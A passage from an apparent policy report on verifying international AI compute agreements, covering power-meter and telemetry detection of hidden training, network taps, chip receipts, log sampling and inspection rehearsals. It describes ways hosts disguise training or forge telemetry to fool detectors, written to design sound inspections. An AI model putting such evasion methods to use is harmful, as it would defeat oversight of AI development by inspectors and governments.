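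The disguise also slowed learning. In experiments with a small language model, the strongest form needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, and another form needed 267% more. A host that used the strongest form to hide a run from the meter would have to explain nearly twice as many accelerator-hours in the monthly balance.

These results are promising, but all the detection rates come from simulations. The model of training power uses published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference power themselves, and nobody has checked it against a real site. Batteries between the meter and the accelerators could smooth out the beat, and a data center might install them anyway to protect the grid. The inspector would then need a meter between the batteries and the accelerators. The detector looks for a beat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second, so it would miss training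 that runs outside that range or without regular exchanges.

The meter's position also affects what the detector can find. In the simulations, it found training runs as small as a fifth of the AI load. The falsely labelled chatbot in the invented account uses 16% of the site's accelerators, slightly below the smallest share the researchers tested. If each hall had its own meter, such a job would make up a larger share of the load on that meter.

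Power readings also offer a much simpler check on claims that machines were idle. In the energy study, an A100 drew 63 to 96 watts with no work running, with the highest reading just after a heavy job. A fully busy one draws about 370 watts. If all 4.0 million hours listed as idle in the account were busy, the site would use at least 1.1 million kilowatt-hours more than the account implies. That is under 5% of what the logged jobs would use at 370 watts per accelerator, so it might go unnoticed on a single meter for the whole site. It would be obvious on a meter for each rack, although a slow job could still be mistaken for normal variation in idle power. The host would have to reveal which machine codes belong to which meter, but not the machines' names or their customers.

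### Living with false alarms

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so even at a 1% false-alarm rate, one meter at an honest site would raise about three false alarms a day, and 50 meters would raise about 144.

A single alarm would also be weak evidence. Suppose an agreement covers 200 meters, and one is at a site that is secretly training a model. In any five-minute period, the honest sites together raise about two false alarms, while the dishonest site raises a true one 96% of the time. An inspector who picked one of those alarms at random would be wrong about two times in three.

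Repeated alarms are far more informative than a single one, because the dishonest site would raise an alarm in nearly every window, compared with one window in a hundred at an honest site. This is why the day-long test works much better. If inspectors restarted it every day on 50 meters, they could expect a false result about once every 20 days, which is rare enough to investigate. In the researchers' simulations of 2,000 honest days, the test raised three false alarms.

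The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which may not be true at a real site. Processing documents in bulk can make power use rise and fall in a steady rhythm much like that of training, so a site that did this every night could trigger the detector every night. Combining more windows would then only make the inspector more confident in the wrong answer. Before relying on the detector, inspectors would need recordings of the site's normal power use at times when they know it isn't training, and a list of the rhythms its harmless work produces. But the host would see the list and could try to make a training run match one of those rhythms.

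### Probes on individual power cables

A probe on one accelerator's power cable gives a much more detailed signal. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million samples a second, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters.

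Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training disguised in four ways. They trained the classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, holding out each in turn. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% when the host mixed inference with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts only a small number of parameters and so leaves a shorter dip. Adding a rule specifically for the dip raised detection to at least 98%. Disguising the training cut its speed by 28% to 69%, depending on the model and the disguise.

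A classifier like this needs examples of training workloads. Checking whether a chip's power use matches what the host declared may work better for verifying a log. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on one H200. He recorded the chip while it was idle and while it ran declared inference, and trained a program only on those recordings. The program then flagged anything unlike them.

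The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including five kinds of disguised training that were not in its training data. Kimpson also ran it continuously, with an alarm whenever it flagged three of the last five windows. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

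One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the observed rate held, 100,000 accelerators would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Even a random sample of 100 accelerators would produce about eleven an hour, so inspectors would have to combine evidence over longer periods.

The method depends on honest reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the program raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle. False alarms like these are easy to notice, but missing a hidden run is more dangerous. When he added a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the program completely missed the hardest hidden run and raised no extra alarms on declared work. Inspectors would have to witness the reference recordings and later run known test cases to check that the alarm still works. They would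 also need recordings from several days, because with a reference from a single day, the program wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

Kimpson's alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. It went off just as readily for scientific calculations as for training. He compares it to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. An alarm would be enough to question one entry in a scheduler log, such as a record that a particular machine ran a chatbot between two and three in the morning.

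Each study used only one accelerator, and Kimpson's used a language model of only 168 million parameters. A site that serves dozens of models would need a reference for every kind of work it declares, and nobody has tested how well the method works with that many references.

### Readings from the chips

Telemetry needs no new equipment because accelerators already measure their own operation. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine standard readings from NVIDIA chips, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. On data from nine GPU models, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall.

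The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. By the end, it detected an average of 95.2% of unfamiliar disguises by evaders who had not studied it. Against evaders who knew how it worked, it caught only 43% to 87% of training that used disguises it had not seen. Training across several GPUs was easier to catch, at 99.6% or more, because the traffic between the chips revealed it. This is encouraging because large training runs use thousands of GPUs.

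These figures hold only if the readings are genuine, but a host that controls its own machines can invent them. It could also replay old readings from a permitted job while it runs a forbidden one. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs chips that sign the readings and protect them from tampering, and monitoring software that the host can't replace.

Telemetry is more useful when the suspect is a customer rather than the host, because a cloud provider checking whether a tenant is secretly training a model can trust readings from its own machines. When the suspect is the host, inspectors could compare the reported power with readings from their own rack meters. Sealing the telemetry every hour would make forgery even harder, but no outside instrument can confirm some readings, such as memory use.

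### Taps on network cables

A host gets little use from a finished model unless it can move the model or its answers out of the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting taps on every cable between the cluster and the outside world to hash and time-stamp everything that goes in or out. The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the host would keep the original data. Later, the inspector would pick some of the hashes at random, and the host would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show which declared work it came from.

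Each side would worry that the other might misuse the taps. The host can check what the inspector receives, because a passive splitter on the optical fibre gives the host a copy of everything sent. The inspector would worry that the host could hide messages in parts of the traffic that don't matter, such as the exact timing of packets. The device therefore resends each packet with new timing and replaces the unimportant fields with random numbers that both sides help generate.

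The inspector doesn't need to check much of the traffic. If a fraction p of the records are false and the inspector tests k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 tests give the inspector a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. The inspector would need about 32,000 tests for the same chance if only one in ten thousand were false.

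For a scheduler log, the taps would be used to check what the host reports about its inference services. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, and the packaging adds about 200 bytes to each token. A service that reported sending a billion output tokens this way in a day should have sent out at least 200 gigabytes. If a host secretly trained a model and served it from the same cluster, that model's answers would also have to pass through the taps, and re-running the declared models should not reproduce them. This comparison is difficult in practice because the same model can give slightly different answers on different runs.

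Taps at the edge of the site would not reveal a secret training run while it is under way. They also depend on physical security, since someone could carry a disk out of the building. Baker and colleagues describe taps inside the cluster, between servers or between individual chips, which could show what the accelerators were working on and which of them were working together. These taps could help show whether jobs with different run labels were parts of one run, but they would also collect far more sensitive data.

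Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical restriction that might make some of this monitoring unnecessary. A host could connect 128 chips to one another with fast links but give the group only a slow link to everything else. The group could still serve a chatbot, since sending text requires little data, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. An inspector would have good reason to believe a log that describes the group's work as inference. The restriction would be less effective against training methods that rarely exchange data.

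### Logs and receipts from the chips

Chips that keep their own records would provide the most direct evidence. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early proposal of this kind. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information to prove how training had produced those weights. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips. A large training run uses so many chips for so long that even a small sample would probably include a chip with one of its snapshots.

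Baker and colleagues describe a later version in which a chip would sign a certificate, like a receipt, for each piece of work. The receipt could confirm that a model came from particular code and data, or that an answer came from a particular model. Secure boot, which allows a chip to run only approved system software, might also stop the host from skipping or deleting receipts. If each receipt included the chip's identity and the time, inspectors could match it to the log's machine codes, start times and end times. The host would need to explain any log entry or receipt that had no match.

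The host owns the chips and may have years to attack them. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related security features from Intel and AMD, according to Intel figures that Baker and colleagues cite. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would add a secure processor next to each chip, so the chips themselves would not need replacing. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it communicates with. A sealed enclosure would protect both, and might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.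 That now looks optimistic, since Kimpson and colleagues write in their 2026 paper on energy that the tamper-resistant readings and trusted monitoring software needed for checks on the chip do not yet exist.

### Which checks are ready

Inspectors could begin with chip counts, invoices and power meters, which rely on familiar equipment or records. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters might be enough to measure a whole data center's power use, but precise readings from each chip might require changes to server design. Metering each rack is a sensible compromise between the two. An agreement would have to provide for the meters before the inspected period, along with seals or cameras to deter tampering and a search for unmetered cables and generators.

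The network taps are at the design stage. The researchers expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, but a system for a working data center would need much more testing. Power-based detection of training is ready for trials at real sites, and inspectors shouldn't treat its alarms as proof until those trials are done.

| Log entry | Best outside check | Who controls the evidence | Ready now? |
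|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of accelerators on site | Physical count, compared with sales records | Inspector and chip sellers | Yes |
| Idle and out-of-service hours | Power meter on each rack | Inspector | Yes, once installed |
| Start and end times | Changes in power on the same meters | Inspector | Yes, for jobs that fill whole racks |
| Machines allocated to a job | Rack meters, to show which machines were busy | Inspector | Partly, because meters don't show whose job it was |
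| Customer code | Invoices and the customer's own records | Customer | Yes, unless the customer is helping the host |
| Run label | Taps between machines, to show which ones worked together | Both sides | No |
| Inference or training | Power patterns from each hall, then probes on a sample of chips | Inspector | Trials only |
| Traffic from inference services | Taps on cables leaving the site | Both sides | No, only a design exists |
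| Operations performed | Signed receipts from the chips, or re-running part of the work | Chip maker, or both sides | No |
| Jobs missing from the log | Monthly balance, with rack meters to test the idle hours | Inspector, using the host's log | Yes, for large gaps |

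## Carrying out and rehearsing the on-site log inspection

States send the IAEA summary reports of their nuclear material accounts, their nuclear plants keep the detailed records, and inspectors visit the plants to check that the two agree. The rules are in INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). A log inspection could work the same way, with the redacted extract as the report and the full scheduler log as the record.

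### The visit, step by step

1. Throughout the inspected period, the host seals its log every hour and the inspectors' power meters record.
2. The inspectors give notice, naming the site and the dates they want to check.
3. Host staff explain the scheduler, its settings and any outages.
4. The host delivers the redacted extract. The inspectors check it against the sealed values and balance the accelerator-hours.
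5. The inspectors select jobs.
6. Host staff open the selected jobs' original records in a room on the host's premises.
7. The two sides try to settle any discrepancies.
8. They review the draft findings together, and the inspectors send the final version to the governments.

Logs have to be sealed before the host receives notice of an inspection because computer records are so easy to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a long delay in a challenge inspection, which one member state can request at a site in another. The host may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them inside the perimeter. An administrator could rewrite a month of job records in an afternoon, whereas a chemical plant would struggle to remove every trace of a banned substance even in 108 hours.

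Short notice matters less once the records are sealed, but it still makes moving machines or cables harder. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice for plants with the most sensitive material and a week for most others. They may also make some routine visits unannounced.

Nuclear and chemical inspectors may not operate the plants they inspect, so by the same rule the host's staff would run the database queries at a data center. The host could make its own screen display false data, so the inspectors check each opened field against its seal on their own computer. That computer then holds some of the host's secrets. At British chemical plants, officials deal with a similar risk by checking that departing inspectors have erased their hard drives, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

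Suppose the inspectors select J-88214, the code for Lindqvist's invented job. The host shows them that C-417 stands for Pellworth Robotics and produces the invoice for 21.2 million accelerator-hours. The rack meters show those machines busy from 3 March to 26 April. The inspectors write "J-88214: consistent" and take nothing else away.

The findings can be short. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA states how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. A log inspection could likewise report the site's capacity, the unexplained accelerator-hours, the number of jobs examined and any open queries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors give the host written preliminary findings at a meeting that must end within 24 hours of the inspection, and a host representative countersigns to show they have read them. The final report follows within ten days, with the host's comments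 attached, and stays confidential.

### What treaties let a host withhold

| Rules | What the host may withhold | What it must offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards (INFCIRC/153) | Copies of sensitive design information, and routine access beyond agreed points in the plant. It may not withhold the accounting records. | A chance to examine the design information on its premises, as often as inspectors need |
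| Additional Protocol | Commercial secrets, and information that would help others make weapons or threaten the site's security | Enough access for credible assurance that nothing is undeclared. If it can't open certain locations, other means of satisfying the IAEA, without delay |
| Routine chemical inspection | Information that the inspection doesn't need | Clarification of anything ambiguous while the inspectors are still there |
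| Challenge chemical inspection | Sensitive papers, equipment and computer displays unrelated to chemical weapons | Every reasonable effort to address the concern by another route, and to show that whatever it covered has no banned use |

The IAEA rule on design information is the closest precedent for opening job records in a room at the data center. The state doesn't have to send the documents anywhere, but it must keep them available for further examination. INFCIRC/153 also requires plants to keep records for at least five years, which would comfortably cover the longest plausible training run.

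Chemical inspections offer a precedent for redacting records. A host may propose "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose some buildings, filing cabinets or documents to inspect. The host may edit the chosen documents to remove unrelated secrets. The UK government advises companies to use such measures sparingly, because routine use looks suspicious and leads to more questions.

Some of these rules would defeat the purpose of an inspection if an AI agreement copied them word for word. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host shroud its computers and log off during a challenge inspection. That is reasonable at a chemical plant, but in a data center the computers are what the inspectors came to check. An AI agreement should therefore list the fields that a host must always hand over, as the recommended redaction schedule does, and allow managed access only for the rest.

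### How many jobs to examine

Inspectors can't open every record, so they need to know what a sample can tell them. Rearranged, the formula for spot-checking network traffic gives n, the number of random draws needed for a chance C of finding at least one false entry when a fraction p are false:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The inspectors need 299 draws for a 95% chance of drawing at least one false entry when 1% of entries are false (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1). They would need about the same number for a log of 10,000 jobs as for one of 4 million.

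This result is misleading if the violation is one large job. In a log of 10,000 jobs, 299 draws with every job equally likely would include a particular job only about 3% of the time, even if it had used 1% of the accelerator-hours. It is better to draw accelerator-hours at random and examine the job each one belongs to. Each draw then has a 1% chance of selecting the large job, and 299 draws include it 95% of the time. Financial auditors use much the same method to find large errors in accounts.

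| What is false in a log of 10,000 jobs | 299 equal draws | 299 draws weighted by accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 jobs, with 1% of the hours between them | 95% | 95% |
| One job with 1% of the hours | 3% | 95% |
| 100 tiny jobs, with 0.01% of the hours between them | 95% | 3% |

Weighted draws miss the tiny jobs, but those jobs hardly matter for a limit on training compute.

The inspectors could examine every job that holds 1% or more of the hours, since there can be at most 100 of them, and use the weighted draws for the rest. The draws still help detect a run that someone has split into smaller jobs, because the chance of hitting some part of it depends only on its total share of the hours. If a draw lands on a weekly total of small jobs, the host can open that total and the inspectors can draw one job from it.

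The number of draws worth making depends on the agreement's limit. The invented site with 100,000 accelerators logged 65.5 million accelerator-hours in a month. At that rate and 40% utilisation, it would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A falsely labelled run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be 0.88% of that total, so 338 weighted draws from the year's log would have a 95% chance of selecting part of the run. A site ten times as large would need about ten times as many draws for the same chance of finding a run of that size.

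Weighted draws depend on the hours in the log. If the host recorded a job at a tenth of its true size, so that it appeared to hold 0.1% of the hours, 299 draws would have only a 26% chance of including it. A job missing from the log could never be drawn. Inspectors should make some draws from the site's whole capacity, by picking a machine and an hour at random and asking what the machine was doing. If the log lists it as idle, they can check that against the rack meter.

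All these percentages assume that the inspectors recognise every false entry they examine. Suppose they recognise only half. If the false entries are separate cases, the chance of catching at least one with 299 draws falls from 95% to 78%, and restoring it would take 598 draws. If the violation is a single job, the chance falls to about 48%, and extra draws barely help because they lead to the same convincing paperwork. If the host can make a false entry indistinguishable from a true one, no sample is large enough. The power meters and invoices therefore matter as much as the number of draws.

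Both sides also have to trust how log entries are selected. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to choose the items they inspect, but a host might suspect them of choosing the jobs that most interest their own companies. After the host seals the log, each side could commit to a secret random number. Both would then reveal their numbers, and the sum would determine which entries to inspect, so neither side could control the result. The inspectors could also choose perhaps 20 entries that look odd.

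The time available may limit the sample size more than the mathematics does. At 20 minutes each, 299 examinations would take about 100 hours, or about 50 if two pairs of inspectors worked in parallel. Fifty hours would fit within the 96 that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, is allowed to spend at some plants. The work would be shorter if some large jobs were drawn more than once, since each would need only one examination.

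### Settling a discrepancy

Suppose a rack meter shows 512 accelerators under heavy load for nine hours on a night when the log lists them as idle. This is a small amount of computing, at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP at 40% utilisation, but the log entry is wrong and the inspectors need to know why.

The inspectors begin with a written query that gives the machine codes, the times and the meter reading. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to let a state clarify such an inconsistency before the agency draws any conclusion. The agency normally also gives the state this chance before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the access. In this case, the host might reply that technicians were stress-testing the machines after a repair.

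If the reply isn't enough, the host discloses more about that one event. It could open the withheld fields of the maintenance record, show the repair ticket and let the inspectors interview the technician. Because the host sealed those fields months earlier, it can't invent a repair record now.

The host may refuse to show a foreign inspector the script if it contains secrets, for example because the machines were testing a customer's unreleased model. A person whom both sides trust could read the script and report only whether it matches the host's explanation, but such people are hard to find and may be targets for bribery.

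An isolated computer could inspect the logs instead of a person. In Cankaya's design, the host loads the evidence into a secure environment that has no outside connection and outputs an answer in a format both sides agreed on in advance. Because neither side trusts the other's chips, machines from different suppliers repeat the calculation and compare results. This protects secrets better than a human reader would, but the computer can run only preprogrammed checks, so a person would cope better with an unexpected explanation.

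If these steps don't resolve the discrepancy, it becomes a formal finding. According to the UK government, the OPCW has three grades of findings. The company corrects minor differences, such as a wrong address, in its next declaration. An "issue requiring further attention" is a serious inaccuracy or omission, such as an undeclared plant, and usually requires a corrected declaration. An "uncertainty" means that inspectors could not verify the declaration because they lacked records or access. Uncertainties are very rare, and other governments take them as a sign that the state may not be complying.

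The inspection should move from one stage to the next automatically. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that formal challenges go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful patron, and propose that anomalies in computing should trigger inspections without an accusation. The same principle could apply within a visit. For example, any query still open after 48 hours could go to the next stage without anyone accusing the host of lying.

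### Fault or deception

Cankaya points out that inspectors can't determine the cause of a technical mismatch from the mismatch alone. A failed hash check might come from cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a mistake in the checking software. Inspections lose much of their power to deter if a host can dismiss every anomaly as a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation.

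A host that can explain away false entries is harder to deter. Cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. If inspectors detect a false entry 95% of the time, but the host can pass off four in five of those detections as software bugs, the effective chance of getting caught is only 19%.

Cankaya wants tests that identify the usual false alarms, and an agreed series of disclosures that always ends by attributing the problem to either error or malice. The tests are clearly necessary, but attribution in every case is probably unrealistic, because some evidence disappears for innocent reasons and intent is hard to prove from one wrong number.

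Under existing treaties, the IAEA's Board of Governors can find that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, even without proof that any was. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule, so that a host that keeps losing records would face consequences even if nobody can show that the losses were deliberate.

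Patterns of errors are more informative than single errors. Suppose tests at honest sites show that 0.5% of entries have a wrong end time. In 299 equal draws, inspectors should expect one or two such errors. The chance of six or more is less than one in 200 if the errors are independent. Honest clock errors should also lengthen recorded job times about as often as they shorten them, so the chance that six would all make the host's computing look smaller is one in 64. Before drawing conclusions, the inspectors should check whether all six errors came from one database outage and so count as a single fault.

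Repair deadlines would also help. A host can blame a broken meter once, but should then have to replace it by a fixed date, with inspectors present.

### Lessons from a warhead exercise

In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain rehearsed an inspection involving much more dangerous secrets than those in scheduler logs. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) explains that the United States played a fictional state called Tachonia and Britain played another called Avalonia. They negotiated which measuring equipment and seals to use, then a detailed protocol for using them. The exercise ended with a visit to verify that Avalonia had dismantled a warhead.

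Much of the trouble was between the monitors and the host. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the monitors didn't expect to justify how they authenticated equipment (checked that it was genuine and working properly). The host expected an equal say, partly because a mistake could make an honest country appear to have failed the inspection. The monitors found the host's questions controlling, and when they refused to answer, the host doubted their sincerity.

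The same dispute could easily arise over software that checks hash-tree proofs. A bug in the inspectors' program could make an unaltered log look altered, so the host has good reason to examine the program. The protocol should settle this in advance, perhaps by having each side write its own program and running both on the same records. It should also specify which requests need a reason.

Similar problems arose in an earlier exercise, when British staff rehearsed a foreign visit to their Burghfield weapons plant in 2002. Several minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2017). Across its exercises with Britain, the agency found that limits on the number of visitors, the availability of escorts and the plant's working hours all made inspections harder. It considers tests in working facilities essential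 for learning what a method can do in practice.

The two countries could take risks because a 1958 agreement allows them to share classified nuclear information. If a method for hiding a secret failed, the secret reached someone who was allowed to know it. A log rehearsal needs similar protection, so early rehearsals should use records whose exposure would do little harm.

### Designing a rehearsal

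As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a mock inspection of an AI data center that tested its scheduler logs. In the closest work, researchers have tried to disguise training from detectors on individual accelerators, and Britain and other states have held practice challenge inspections with the OPCW. Neither tests whether inspectors can determine the truth from a redacted log when the host argues with them.

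A rehearsal needs a cluster, a host team, an inspection team and a separate planting team. For two weeks, the cluster would run a known mixture of training, chatbots and scientific work, with a meter on every rack. The planting team would keep an accurate record of each job and then prepare many versions of the log:

- Honest versions contain only innocent anomalies, such as a database outage, a wrong clock, a corrected end time or a stress test after a repair.
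- Dishonest versions also contain a violation, such as a false label, hours moved between customers or a missing job.

Before each round, the planting team would seal a list of what it had planted, so that nobody could dispute the answers afterwards. The host team should know about any violation and try to defend it, because a surprised host would be too easy to catch. The inspectors should not know whether the round contains a violation.

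A rehearsal can use scaled-down violations. With a pretend limit of 10²² FLOP, 1,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach the limit in about seven hours at 40% utilisation.

| Score | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of dishonest rounds in which the inspectors found the violation |
| False accusation | Share of honest rounds that ended in a finding of deception |
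| Unresolved cases | Share of rounds that ended without an explanation, counted separately for honest and dishonest hosts |
| Information leaked | How many customers and model details outsiders can identify from the inspectors' notes, beyond what they can guess without them |
| Time | Hours that each side spent on each selected job and each query |

Unresolved cases need their own score. Otherwise, inspectors could avoid every false accusation by never reaching a conclusion. The leakage score needs a baseline of how many customers outsiders can name from public information alone. If they can name four of 20 that way and six with the notes, the inspection exposed two.

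A handful of rounds would be enough to find practical problems, but not to estimate error rates precisely. If inspectors made no false accusations in ten honest rounds, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 honest rounds without a false accusation. Reusing the same two weeks of computing makes that many rounds feasible, but each inspection team should see the cluster only once, because a returning team would soon learn what normal activity there looks like.

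The rounds could also test who makes a good inspector. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If trained auditors performed as well as engineers, an inspectorate would be much easier to staff.

### Where to hold it

Switzerland's Alps supercomputer is a strong candidate for the rehearsal. It has more than 10,000 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips, and researchers used it to develop Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are public. Records of that work would expose few commercial secrets, and Switzerland may be acceptable to both American and Chinese observers. Other users of Alps would still need protection, so the rehearsal should run on a separate part of the machine or include only volunteers' jobs.

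A smaller cluster might be better for the first attempt. Japan's SAKURAONE is one option because its operators have already measured traffic between its machines. The French physics center that released a year of Slurm records could test the paperwork even without a large AI workload.

A rehearsal on a public cluster can't reproduce every condition of a real inspection. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 accelerators that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so Alps is small compared with the sites that an agreement would mainly cover. Its users also have less to hide than a company with a secret model, and less reason to resist questions. A later rehearsal would need a commercial provider and a few paying customers willing to have their records examined.

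Nuclear arms control offers some precedent for starting small. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later expanded to all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Governments could likewise begin with voluntary log inspections at public clusters, then extend them to commercial sites once hosts had seen how much the inspectors learned.
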